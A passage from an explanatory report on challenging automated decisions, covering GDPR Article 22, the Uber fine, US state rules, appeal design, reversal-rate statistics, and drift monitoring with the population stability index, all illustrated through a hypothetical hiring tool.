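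The employer could comply by telling the applicant that the software found no work experience in the last six years and gave her 31 points, that the cut-off was 58, and that she would have scored 64 with ordinary office work in those years. From this short explanation she can see what to dispute, and it reveals almost nothing about the vendor's model. But the employer can calculate the score of 64 only if the vendor has kept the version of the model that was used to reject her.

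The right to this kind of explanation is secure only for decisions that Article 22 covers. An employer that can show real human involvement may therefore owe the person affected much less.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of French drivers. There were 171 drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

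The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. They were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

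Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

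That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers the practice affected. Uber's point about brief suspensions may be stronger, because losing an hour's income is different from losing a month's, and a court could decide that some suspensions were too short to be "similarly significant".

The size of the fine depends on the company's revenue as well as the harm. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion. The GDPR's limit of 4% of turnover would have allowed a fine of €1.78 billion, more than twice what the authority imposed.

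None of the money goes to the drivers, who must claim compensation separately. A Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action. For a driver whom the software blocked in 2018, having a person review the case that week would have been better than a regulator's decision eight years later.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, which is separate from the duty to tell them that an AI system helps make decisions about them.

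| Law | Which decisions | What notice | Who reviews | What an affected person can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | That such decisions happen, their logic and likely consequences | A person at the organisation | Explanation and reconsideration |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (since 5 February 2026) | The same, defined as having no "meaningful human involvement" | Information about the decisions taken | A person at the organisation | Reconsideration |
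| AI Act, Article 86 (with the delayed high-risk rules) | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Under Article 26, that the system is in use | Nobody | Explanation only |
| California's privacy rules (duties from 1 January 2027) | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on jobs, loans, housing, education or health care | Before use | A qualified person, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | Explanation, and an opt-out or appeal unless an exception applies |
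| Colorado's replacement law (from 1 January 2027) | Technology materially influences an important decision, such as hiring | Before use, with an explanation after an adverse outcome | A person, where commercially reasonable | Correction of wrong data and reconsideration |

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation no longer needs one of the EU's three grounds to make a solely automated decision, as long as it provides the safeguards. The strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A British employer could therefore lawfully let a tool reject 7,000 people without anyone reading their applications, if it informed them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

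Under the Act, people's right to contest a decision depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in it, and organisations judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's draft guidance applies the test to each candidate. But ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define certain cases as having meaningful human involvement. A government under pressure from employers could use this power to remove the right to contest in those cases without changing the safeguards themselves.

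Article 86 of the AI Act has the widest scope of the European rules because it isn't limited to solely automated decisions. If a recruiter rejects an applicant partly because of a high-risk tool's ranking, and the applicant believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't give her a right to have the decision reviewed. She probably can't rely on it before December 2027, when the high-risk rules for hiring start to apply.

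**California's** rules contain a large exception for hiring. A business doesn't have to offer applicants an opt-out, or an appeal in its place, if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer's tool wrongly rejects 400 of 2,800 suitable applicants, or about 14%. It is debatable whether a tool with that error rate "works", and the business makes the first assessment itself.

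The rules also define human involvement, which requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test is outside the rules on automated decisions, much as it would be in Europe.

**Colorado** passed a broader law in 2024, which required impact assessments and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law places fewer duties on organisations but still covers decisions that technology only influences, so adding a person doesn't automatically take a decision outside it. However, the qualification "commercially reasonable" could let organisations avoid many human reviews. Employers will be tempted to argue that reviewing thousands of rejections by hand would cancel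 most of the savings from automation, which would be true if each review took five minutes.

### The dispute over changing Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the one that delayed the AI Act. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It also wanted the contract exception to apply even when the decision could be made by non-automated means. The safeguards, including the right to contest, would have stayed.

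This would help the invented employer a great deal. Its recruiters could read every application in 833 hours, which at present is a strong argument that automated rejection isn't necessary. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer count against the employer.

The European Trade Union Institute tested the change on past workplace cases, including that of the four Uber drivers. Turki reports that the institute concluded Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though people could have done the work. This conclusion is a prediction of how a court would apply a rule that doesn't exist yet. The argument is plausible, but Uber would still have had to show that the detection was necessary in some sense, and the drivers would still have had a right to human intervention.

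Member states propose to undo part of the Commission's change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, says that the Council's compromise keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, restores the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions. But its preamble keeps the Commission's idea that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also take. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as an article does, so the employer could cite this statement in its defence but could not be sure that a court would accept it.

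The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Details may have changed after the May draft. Negotiations with Parliament can begin only once Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft by Parliament's negotiators largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions.

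Business groups mostly argue about the whole package, not Article 22. In FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), European technology associations say that companies should spend less time on compliance and more on building and growing. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplification. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council shortens the law, lengthens the preamble and leaves more to regulators. On Article 22, for example, an employer that wanted a clear answer on necessity would get one sentence of guidance and have to wait for regulators and courts to interpret it.

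Privacy and labour groups object to the change of principle. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, says the Commission's text moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argues that the text would make automated decisions easier. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the Council's apparent decision to drop the new structure.

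One neglected argument for the Commission's approach is that if employers could openly automate rejections, some might stop pretending that a recruiter makes them, and applicants would then learn that they can contest the result. But a right to contest helps only those who know about it and have the energy to use it, whereas a ban protects all 7,000 rejected people.

### When adding a person removes the right

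The most serious gap in Article 22 would remain under every version of the amendment. Consider how the same employer could handle its rejections in Europe:

| What happens to the 7,000 rejections | Suitable people still rejected | Right to contest under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads them | 400 | Yes, if the employer can automate them lawfully at all |
| Recruiters glance and click "confirm" | About 400 | Yes in principle, but the employer will probably deny it |
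| Recruiters review them properly but miss most errors | 280 | No |

In the second row, the law supports the applicant, but she may never find out. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions won't tell her that software did. Her best evidence would be a record, held by the employer, showing that the recruiter had her CV open for 19 seconds. The Uber drivers succeeded with help from organisations that knew how to ask for data, but most rejected applicants don't have that help.

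It is harder to justify denying the 280 people in the third row a right to contest. They were suitable, but the tool put them in the reject pile and a person left them there. Because that person was meaningfully involved, Article 22 gives them no right to contest the decision. The usual defence is that people rejected by a recruiter who uses no software have no such right either, and can still sue for discrimination. That is consistent, but it assumes that a recruiter who uses the tool judges independently of it. Experiments on human oversight have found that biased recommendations can change people's choices even when they know about the bias.

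An employer can close this gap without new legislation by letting every rejected applicant contest the outcome, whether a person or the tool made the decision, and saying so in the rejection email.

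## Running an appeals process that can reverse decisions

An employer that lets every rejected applicant appeal still needs someone who can find a mistake and reverse the decision while a job is still open. If, as before, nobody reads the 7,000 rejections before they go out, an appeal is the first time a person looks at the application.

### From the rejection email to the remedy

The applicant scored 31 against a cut-off of 58 because the tool missed her part-time bookkeeping. Her appeal depends first on the rejection email. Gaikwad and colleagues judge AI rules partly by asking where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the decision, and both questions also apply to this email. If it only thanks her for her interest, she will probably assume that a recruiter preferred someone else.

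She also needs reasons specific enough to dispute, such as the six-year gap the software recorded. The employer could attach the data the tool extracted from her CV so she can check it for errors.

Filing an appeal should take minutes, cost nothing and leave room for an explanation and documents. A reviewer who sees only a ticked box marked "I disagree" can't tell why the applicant disagrees. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Such shortcomings can lead to a fine of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's note *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

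Some appeals achieve nothing unless the organisation suspends the effect of its decision. If an employer holds interviews next week but doesn't rule on a rejected applicant's appeal until next month, the applicant may win after someone else has been hired. The employer can't freeze every vacancy when someone complains, but it can keep an interview slot open until the deadline for appeals has passed. Suspension matters even more when a decision takes away something a person already has, such as a benefit or an account they use to earn money.

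The reviewer must not have made or approved the first decision. Like any reviewer, she should read the CV before the score and have the power to overrule the tool. An employer can make the review useless by rerunning the tool on the same wrong data, because the score will again be 31.

The applicant should get an answer by a published date, with reasons that address what she wrote. A time limit without a duty to give reasons can make reviews worse, because "we stand by our decision" is the quickest answer to write.

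Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a credible second look includes remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. The employer should give this applicant an interview or, if the job has been filled, guarantee her one for the next similar job. It should also correct her record, or the tool will reject her again in the autumn.

If she loses the appeal, she should be able to go to someone the employer doesn't control, such as a regulator, an equality body or a court. These routes are slow, and few people will sue over one interview. An employer could pay for an outside arbitrator, though it shouldn't be able to replace one who often rules against it.

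Once the reviewer knows that the tool overlooks part-time work in a certain CV layout, the last step is to search the decision records for other applicants affected by the same fault and re-read their applications. Organisations can easily skip this step because the person who complained is satisfied and nobody else is asking for it.

### Contesting a decision and seeking a better one next time

Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision in future. For example, a bank might tell a borrower to pay off another loan before reapplying. Those who offer recourse treat the present decision as correct, while someone who contests a decision believes it was wrong when the organisation made it.

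Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that researchers have worked out recourse in much more detail, and they try to define contesting just as exactly. In slightly simplified notation, their definitions use these quantities:

- **y** is 1 if the applicant really is suitable and 0 if she isn't. The employer can't observe this directly when it decides.
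- **x** stands for the true facts about her, of the kinds that the tool uses. **r** is the tool's record of those facts, which may contain errors.
- **p(x)** is the true probability that someone with those facts is suitable, and **m(r)** is the tool's estimate of it.
- **t** is the cut-off.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Correct in fact | Pass her if y = 1 |
| Correct on the evidence | Pass her if p(x) > t |
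| The actual decision | Pass her if m(r) > t |

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the one that is correct in fact, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the one that is correct on the evidence. If the tool's score is read as a percentage, t is 0.58 and the bookkeeper's m(r) is 0.31.

A rejection can be justified by the evidence even though the applicant could do the job. If half the applicants with the same recorded facts are suitable, each has a 0.5 probability of being suitable. They all fall below the cut-off of 0.58, so the employer rejects them all, including the half who could do the job. The employer accepted such mistakes when it chose the cut-off.

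Both definitions hold the employer to its own standards. This is useful because most disputes never reach a court, and an employer that wants suitable staff has its own reason to reverse a decision once it sees that it rejected a suitable person. But the definitions don't help an applicant who thinks the requirement itself is unfair.

### Why an explanation seldom proves a mistake

Suppose the employer tells an applicant with 23 months' experience that she would have passed with 24. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to her data that would have changed the result. She objects that one month can't matter and that she and an applicant with 24 months deserve the same decision.

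If she is right, the tool has made a mistake, but perhaps it should have rejected the person with 24 months too. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the applicant's intuition is correct, the explanation shows only that the tool errs somewhere near her case. The intuition can also be wrong. For example, a bank has a good reason to lend to an 18-year-old but not to an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because the younger one can't legally take on the loan.

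LIME, another common method, uses a simple formula to approximate how the tool scores one applicant and others like them. The formula shows whether each fact about the applicant raises or lowers the score. If more experience appears to lower the score, and the formula fits the tool closely enough, the tool must be getting some score wrong for applicants like this one. The error may still be too small to change any decision.

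The paper reaches a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that nearly always lead the tool to the same decision. This conclusion is less convincing, because if an applicant has a qualification that really is sufficient for passing, her rejection is wrong whether or not she has an explanation of it. The difficulty is proving that the qualification is sufficient.

Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so a mistake in a similar case is weak evidence that a particular person's decision was wrong, but it can still justify a review. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard. An employer with few appeals doesn't need even that standard, because it can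 review them all.

### Three kinds of evidence that justify a reversal

Wrong input data are the clearest case for reversal. The bookkeeper's CV lists work that the tool's record leaves out, so r differs from x. If the employer corrects the record and the tool now gives her 61, she passes by the employer's own rule. An employer that still refused would have to argue that its tool is unreliable, which would also undermine the first score. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to find such errors by seeing their data and trying a limited number of alternative inputs.

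Another applicant's record is correct but incomplete. She spent two years in the same job as a temp, and her former supervisor will confirm that she did it well. Her CV names only the temp agency, and the application form has no space for references. Her rejection was correct on the facts the tool used, but the supervisor's reference justifies reversing it. Freiesleben and colleagues apply the philosophical principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They prove that if decisions are the best possible given the facts available, extra facts do not increase the average number of mistakes.

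In practice, reviewers fall short of the best possible decisions. Applicants send only the evidence that favours them, so a reviewer who reads twenty glowing references may become too generous. The applicant also has to explain why her new fact matters, because the tool cannot weigh it. Some mistakes cannot be proved at the time. For example, a borrower may look certain to default but later win the lottery and repay.

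The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally accurate models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the vendor trains 20 such models and tries them on an applicant who scored 55, and twelve reject her while eight pass her. Whichever decision is correct on the evidence, at least eight of the 20 models are wrong, so a model picked at random from this set has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

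This is a good reason not to let one model decide, but it doesn't show that she is suitable, and more of the models reject her than pass her. The employer could have a person decide such cases. Agreement between the models would prove little, because all 20 may have learned from the same data to mark down career breaks. Usually only the vendor can train the extra models, so the employer would have to get the vendor to agree to this in the contract.

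According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence, but no court ruling they cite establishes a right to evidence of disagreement between models.

### Letting applicants question the tool

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactual explanations if the applicant can choose the questions. An employer that picks the explanation can pick a harmless one. For example, it could truthfully tell a woman that she would have passed with one more internship, without mentioning that she would also have passed if she were a man, which would be much more useful for her to know.

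Explanations that help an applicant with recourse, meaning getting a better decision in future, are mostly useless for contesting the decision she already has. Recourse depends on facts she can change, such as her experience. To prove discrimination, she needs to see whether the decision would change if her sex, race or another fact the employer has no right to use were different, and she mostly can't change those facts.

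She may also have to test these characteristics in combination, because changing only her race or only her sex might leave the result unchanged while changing both reverses it. With five characteristics there are 31 combinations to try, even if each has only one alternative value.

Counterfactuals are a clumsy way to find other errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank refused because its records wrongly showed too much debt relative to her income. She might discover the error from a counterfactual that mentions her debt-to-income ratio, but the bank could simply show her its figures and ask whether they are right.

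Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Without a limit, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information. People need the case worker because they often don't know which of their circumstances matter. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job seeker with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a lawsuit over personality tests, and who might not have thought to ask what would have happened with a different test result. They acknowledge that case workers cost money and leave open how much is reasonable to spend.

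All of this concerns individual decisions. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) hold that people should also be able to challenge whether the system itself is legitimate and just. Huang and Grote prefer the narrower definition because defending a whole system takes different information from what a person needs to overturn one decision.

That is a good reason to keep two procedures, but not to drop one. An applicant who writes that unbroken employment shouldn't count at all is objecting to a job requirement, not to an error in her record. The person reviewing her appeal probably can't change the requirements, so the employer should pass the objection to someone who can and tell her what that person decided.

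### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Of the 400 people the tool wrongly rejects, 20 appeal. So do 66 of the 6,600 it rightly rejects.

| | Wrongly rejected | Rightly rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 400 | 6,600 | 7,000 |
| Appeals | 20 | 66 | 86 |
| Successful appeals | 15 | 5 | 20 |

- Reversal rate: 20 ÷ 86 = 23%
- Error rate among rejections: 400 ÷ 7,000 = 5.7%
- Share of wronged people who get a remedy: 15 ÷ 400 = 3.75%

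A journalist who saw only the 23% might report that the tool gets almost a quarter of its rejections wrong, which is four times too high. A manager might divide the 20 reversals by 7,000 and report an error rate of 0.3%, which is far too low. Both would be using the results of people who appealed to judge the decisions about people who didn't.

The reviewers in this example are quite good, since they uphold three in four justified appeals. But 380 of the 385 wronged people who get no remedy never appealed, so a better rejection email could help hundreds of people, while better reviewers could help at most five more.

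A clear email and an easy form would also make the reversal rate look worse. Perhaps 80 of the wrongly rejected applicants and 660 of the rightly rejected would appeal. At the same success rates, 60 of the first group and 50 of the second would win, so the reversal rate would fall to 15% even though four times as many wronged people would get a remedy. At half an hour per appeal, the employer would spend 370 hours on appeals instead of 43. That would use up most of the 583 hours the tool saves, so it would be worth adding a quick first check to sort out the plainly unsuitable applicants.

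### What American health insurers' appeals reveal

The best large-scale figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose within the public Medicare programme. Insurers often require approval before treatment, and some use AI to review the requests. The published figures don't separate decisions involving AI from purely human ones.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials.

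In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed, but that doesn't mean four in five of all denials were wrong. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, took a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019. Coding experts read the files, and doctors examined some of the medical records. The watchdog estimated that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

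Part of the gap probably arises because people appeal the cases they expect to win. Appeals can also include documents missing from the original request, so a reversal doesn't always mean the insurer misjudged the information it had.

In 3% of cases in the watchdog's sample, insurers denied a valid request and then reversed the denial within three months. That was fewer than a quarter of the wrongly denied requests. Yet the insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that somebody appealed. The sample was small, but it suggests that reviews worked for the people who asked for them.

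Even a successful appeal can come late. A woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that her doctors needed to see how far the cancer had spread. The watchdog's doctor found that the original request had contained enough information to approve the scan.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 67% for 2025. This figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7% may be due to the difference in method. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the latest overall share appealed is still the 11.5% for 2024.

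The reversal rate also varies by type of care. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from June 2026, found that patients appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities and that insurers reversed 95% of those. For long-term care hospitals, the reversal rate was 36%, according to the same office's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. A 95% reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for skilled nursing denials, but it is a strong reason to re-read the 82% that nobody appealed.

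Outside review may make insurers more careful. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid managed care and the federal insurance marketplace face no automatic outside medical review, and they reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively. The watchdog has suggested that the lack of automatic review explains some of the difference between their reversal rates and those in Medicare Advantage. The comparison can't prove this, because the programmes cover different people. Automatic referral also means that a sick patient doesn't have to file a second appeal.

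### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. In the Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of 165 million contested decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million decided complaints in the second half of 2025 alone, with a reversal rate of 39.1%. These are the platforms' own figures, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of them.

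Users who lose an appeal can go to an outside dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in closed cases. Courthouse News reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, sided with users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. It had received nearly 10,000 complaints by then, but only about a third were within its remit. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 complaints, Courthouse News reports.

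Outside reviewers therefore seem to reverse decisions more often than the platforms do, although they see a tiny and probably unusual share of the disputes. Two-thirds of the Centre's early complainants filed a case that it couldn't hear. A rejection email should name an outside body only if that body accepts such cases.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide that people had claimed benefits fraudulently, often with no human involvement. MiDAS followed programmed rules and didn't learn from data. One rule spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across every week of the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden a job.

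Nearly every step of the appeal failed. The agency sent questions and notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, so many missed the deadline. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds from people who didn't know they had been accused.

Robert Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) that the state later reviewed accusations made using the system. Of the 40,195 made by the software alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 made with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The software may have passed different kinds of cases to staff, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much people helped, but an error rate of 44% is still very high.

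In total, there were about 44,000 false accusations. The agency re-examined the old cases only after lawsuits and political pressure, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action begun in 2015. An appeal could have cleared one person in weeks if she had known about the accusation in time.

### What people think of appeals

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several appeal designs in an online experiment about Facebook's moderation. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt. None of the designs scored better than having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision but also objected to automation, inconsistency and the aim of moderating content, which supports Alfrink and colleagues' broader view.

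Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, which used 267 participants and an imaginary loan application. The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. There was no evidence that human oversight had an effect. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a suspended account and a refused loan are different situations, and people may already have had firm opinions about Facebook.

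In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. One reason they gave for calling a process fair was that it seemed more likely to produce a favourable outcome.

All three studies measured opinions, which an employer could improve without correcting any mistakes. Applicants might rate a reviewer highly for being friendly and listening carefully, even if that reviewer rejected every appeal. An employer that surveys its applicants should therefore also test whether its appeal reviewers reverse rejections that are known to be wrong.

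### Appeals, collective challenges and looking for errors

An appeal can bring in facts that only the person appealing has. In the example, no audit of the employer's files would have turned up the temp's former supervisor. But appeals favour people with time, confidence and someone to help with the form, and here they reach only 15 of 400.

In a collective challenge, many people share the cost of lawyers and experts, and they can show a pattern that isn't visible in any single case. Thousands of people in Michigan could point to the same faulty rules, whereas one claimant could only insist that she hadn't lied. But collective challenges take years and need a common cause. The bookkeeper and the temp were both wrongly rejected for unrelated reasons, so a joint case would suit neither of them well. Rejected applicants also don't know one another, so a union or a digital rights group usually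 has to find them.

The employer can act faster than either because it holds the records. Long career breaks account for 160 of its 400 wrong rejections. If the tool rejected 600 of the 800 applicants with such breaks, re-reading those 600 applications at five minutes each would take 50 hours. Recruiters who know what to look for might recognise three in four of the 160 wrongly rejected applicants, as the appeal reviewers do, and so find 120 people, compared with the 15 found through 86 appeals in 43 hours.

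This works only for errors that somebody has already noticed, often because of a successful appeal. The employer must also want to find the mistakes. If it finds 120, it has to contact 120 people who may then claim compensation, so its lawyers may advise it not to look. Collective challenges matter most against an organisation that follows that advice, because a court or regulator can order it to look.

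## Monitoring in use, incidents and switching a system off

Searching old rejections finds mistakes a tool has already made. The employer also has to notice when the tool starts making mistakes more often, which can happen long after everyone agreed it was good enough.

Suppose the employer has chosen the lower cut-off, which passes 4,000 applicants and wrongly rejects about 150 a year, below the limit of 250.

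### How an approved tool goes wrong

Suppose 90 of those 150 people are among the 800 applicants with long career breaks. The recruitment team then starts advertising on a website for parents returning to work, and the number of applicants with long breaks rises to 2,000, while the total stays at 10,000. If the tool's error rate for each group doesn't change, it will wrongly reject 225 people with long breaks and 52 others. That total of 277 a year is over the limit, even though the software hasn't changed.

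A new use can have the same effect. If a manager starts using the tool for warehouse jobs, the employer doesn't know its error rate for forklift drivers, because it tested the tool only on office applicants.

Other problems start with a change to the system. The vendor releases a version that reads CVs differently, a recruiter adds "prefer steady careers" to a chatbot's instructions, or the IT department connects an agent to the email system. Each change looks routine to the person making it. Sometimes even the vendor doesn't know what has changed, because its tool runs on a language model that another company can change.

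### What the employer can see, and when

| When | Evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Inputs (such as the share of applicants with career breaks), scores, pass rates, override rates, complaints | Doesn't establish whether a decision was right |
| Weeks or months later | Recruiters' verdicts on re-read samples, results of appeals, performance of new staff | Many more rejections have gone out by then |
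| Never | How rejected applicants would have done in the job | The employer can only estimate it |

If recruiters overrule the tool less often than last year, for example, the tool may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped checking its output.

Job performance is better evidence, but it comes late. If hiring takes two months and probation another six, the employer will have rejected about 4,000 more people before it can judge the first staff hired through a new version. It will also learn only about people the tool passed. A lender can learn about the people it would normally refuse by lending to a few of them chosen at random. An employer would find that expensive, because only 150 of the 6,000 rejected applicants are suitable. If it picked 60 of them at random, it could expect only one or two to be suitable.

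Re-reading rejected CVs is the realistic substitute, although it measures what recruiters think of an application rather than how well the applicant would have done the job. It also takes a long time to reveal a change. Recruiters who re-read 83 rejections a month will find about two mistakes in a normal month and about four after the advertising campaign. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the employer would need roughly six months of samples to be reasonably sure that something had changed.

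But the share of applicants with long breaks rises from 8% to 20% in the first month, which is easy to see on a chart. Recruiters could then re-read only that month's rejections with long breaks, perhaps 110 applications, in about nine hours. They would find up to 19 mistakes. The employer should use the quick figures to decide which applications to re-read.

### Measuring drift with the stability index

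Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or the results it produces. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index (PSI). They divide scores into bands and compare each band's actual share of applicants now, *a*, with its expected share, *e*, usually taken from when they built or approved the system:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Σ means adding up the results for all the bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors are both positive when a band grows and both negative when it shrinks, so their product is positive either way, and growth in one band can't cancel out shrinkage in another.

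Suppose applicants start using chatbots to tailor their CVs to the job advertisement, and scores rise:

| Score | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 40 to 69 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 70 or more | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.063** |

*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the usual thresholds for the population stability index. A value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 indicates a small change, and a value above 0.25 indicates a substantial change. A value of 0.06 therefore does not trigger an alert.

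Yet the top band has grown by half. If the cut-off lies in the middle band and the scores there haven't changed, the tool now passes 5,000 people a year instead of 4,000, which gives recruiters another 83 hours of reading. An employer that raised the cut-off to avoid the extra reading would reject suitable people who had written their own CVs.

The alarm levels are rules of thumb, and 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. The levels also stay the same regardless of the number of applicants. With three bands and only 20 applicants, chance alone produces an index of about 0.1 on average. With 833 applicants, a normal month for this employer, the average is about 0.002. A reading of 0.063 is therefore unremarkable for a specialist vacancy with 20 applicants, but very strong evidence of change for a month of office jobs.

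Even a large change can fail to trigger a fixed alarm. In the 2022 simulation, one variable's index averaged above 0.25 but was below that level in 27.5% of the simulated data sets. Conversely, a small change in a tiny band can raise the index disproportionately. If a band grows from 0.1% to 2% of applicants, a gain of only 190 people in 10,000, it adds 0.057 to the index, almost as much as the whole change in the table.

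*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a formula for the index's standard error, which lets users test whether a change is larger than chance would explain. This addresses the problem of small samples, but in large samples a test can detect changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes an alternative by Du Pisanie and Visagie, which tests whether the change exceeds a tolerance the user chooses. The employer then has to decide how much change it can accept, which is more useful than debating small differences in the index, such as whether 0.09 is safer than 0.11.

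A simpler check would have caught the chatbot CVs. The employer could track just the top band's share and investigate whenever it falls outside 16% to 24%. With 833 applicants a month and an expected share of 20%, the share would almost never leave that range by chance. A share of 30% would prompt an investigation in the first month.

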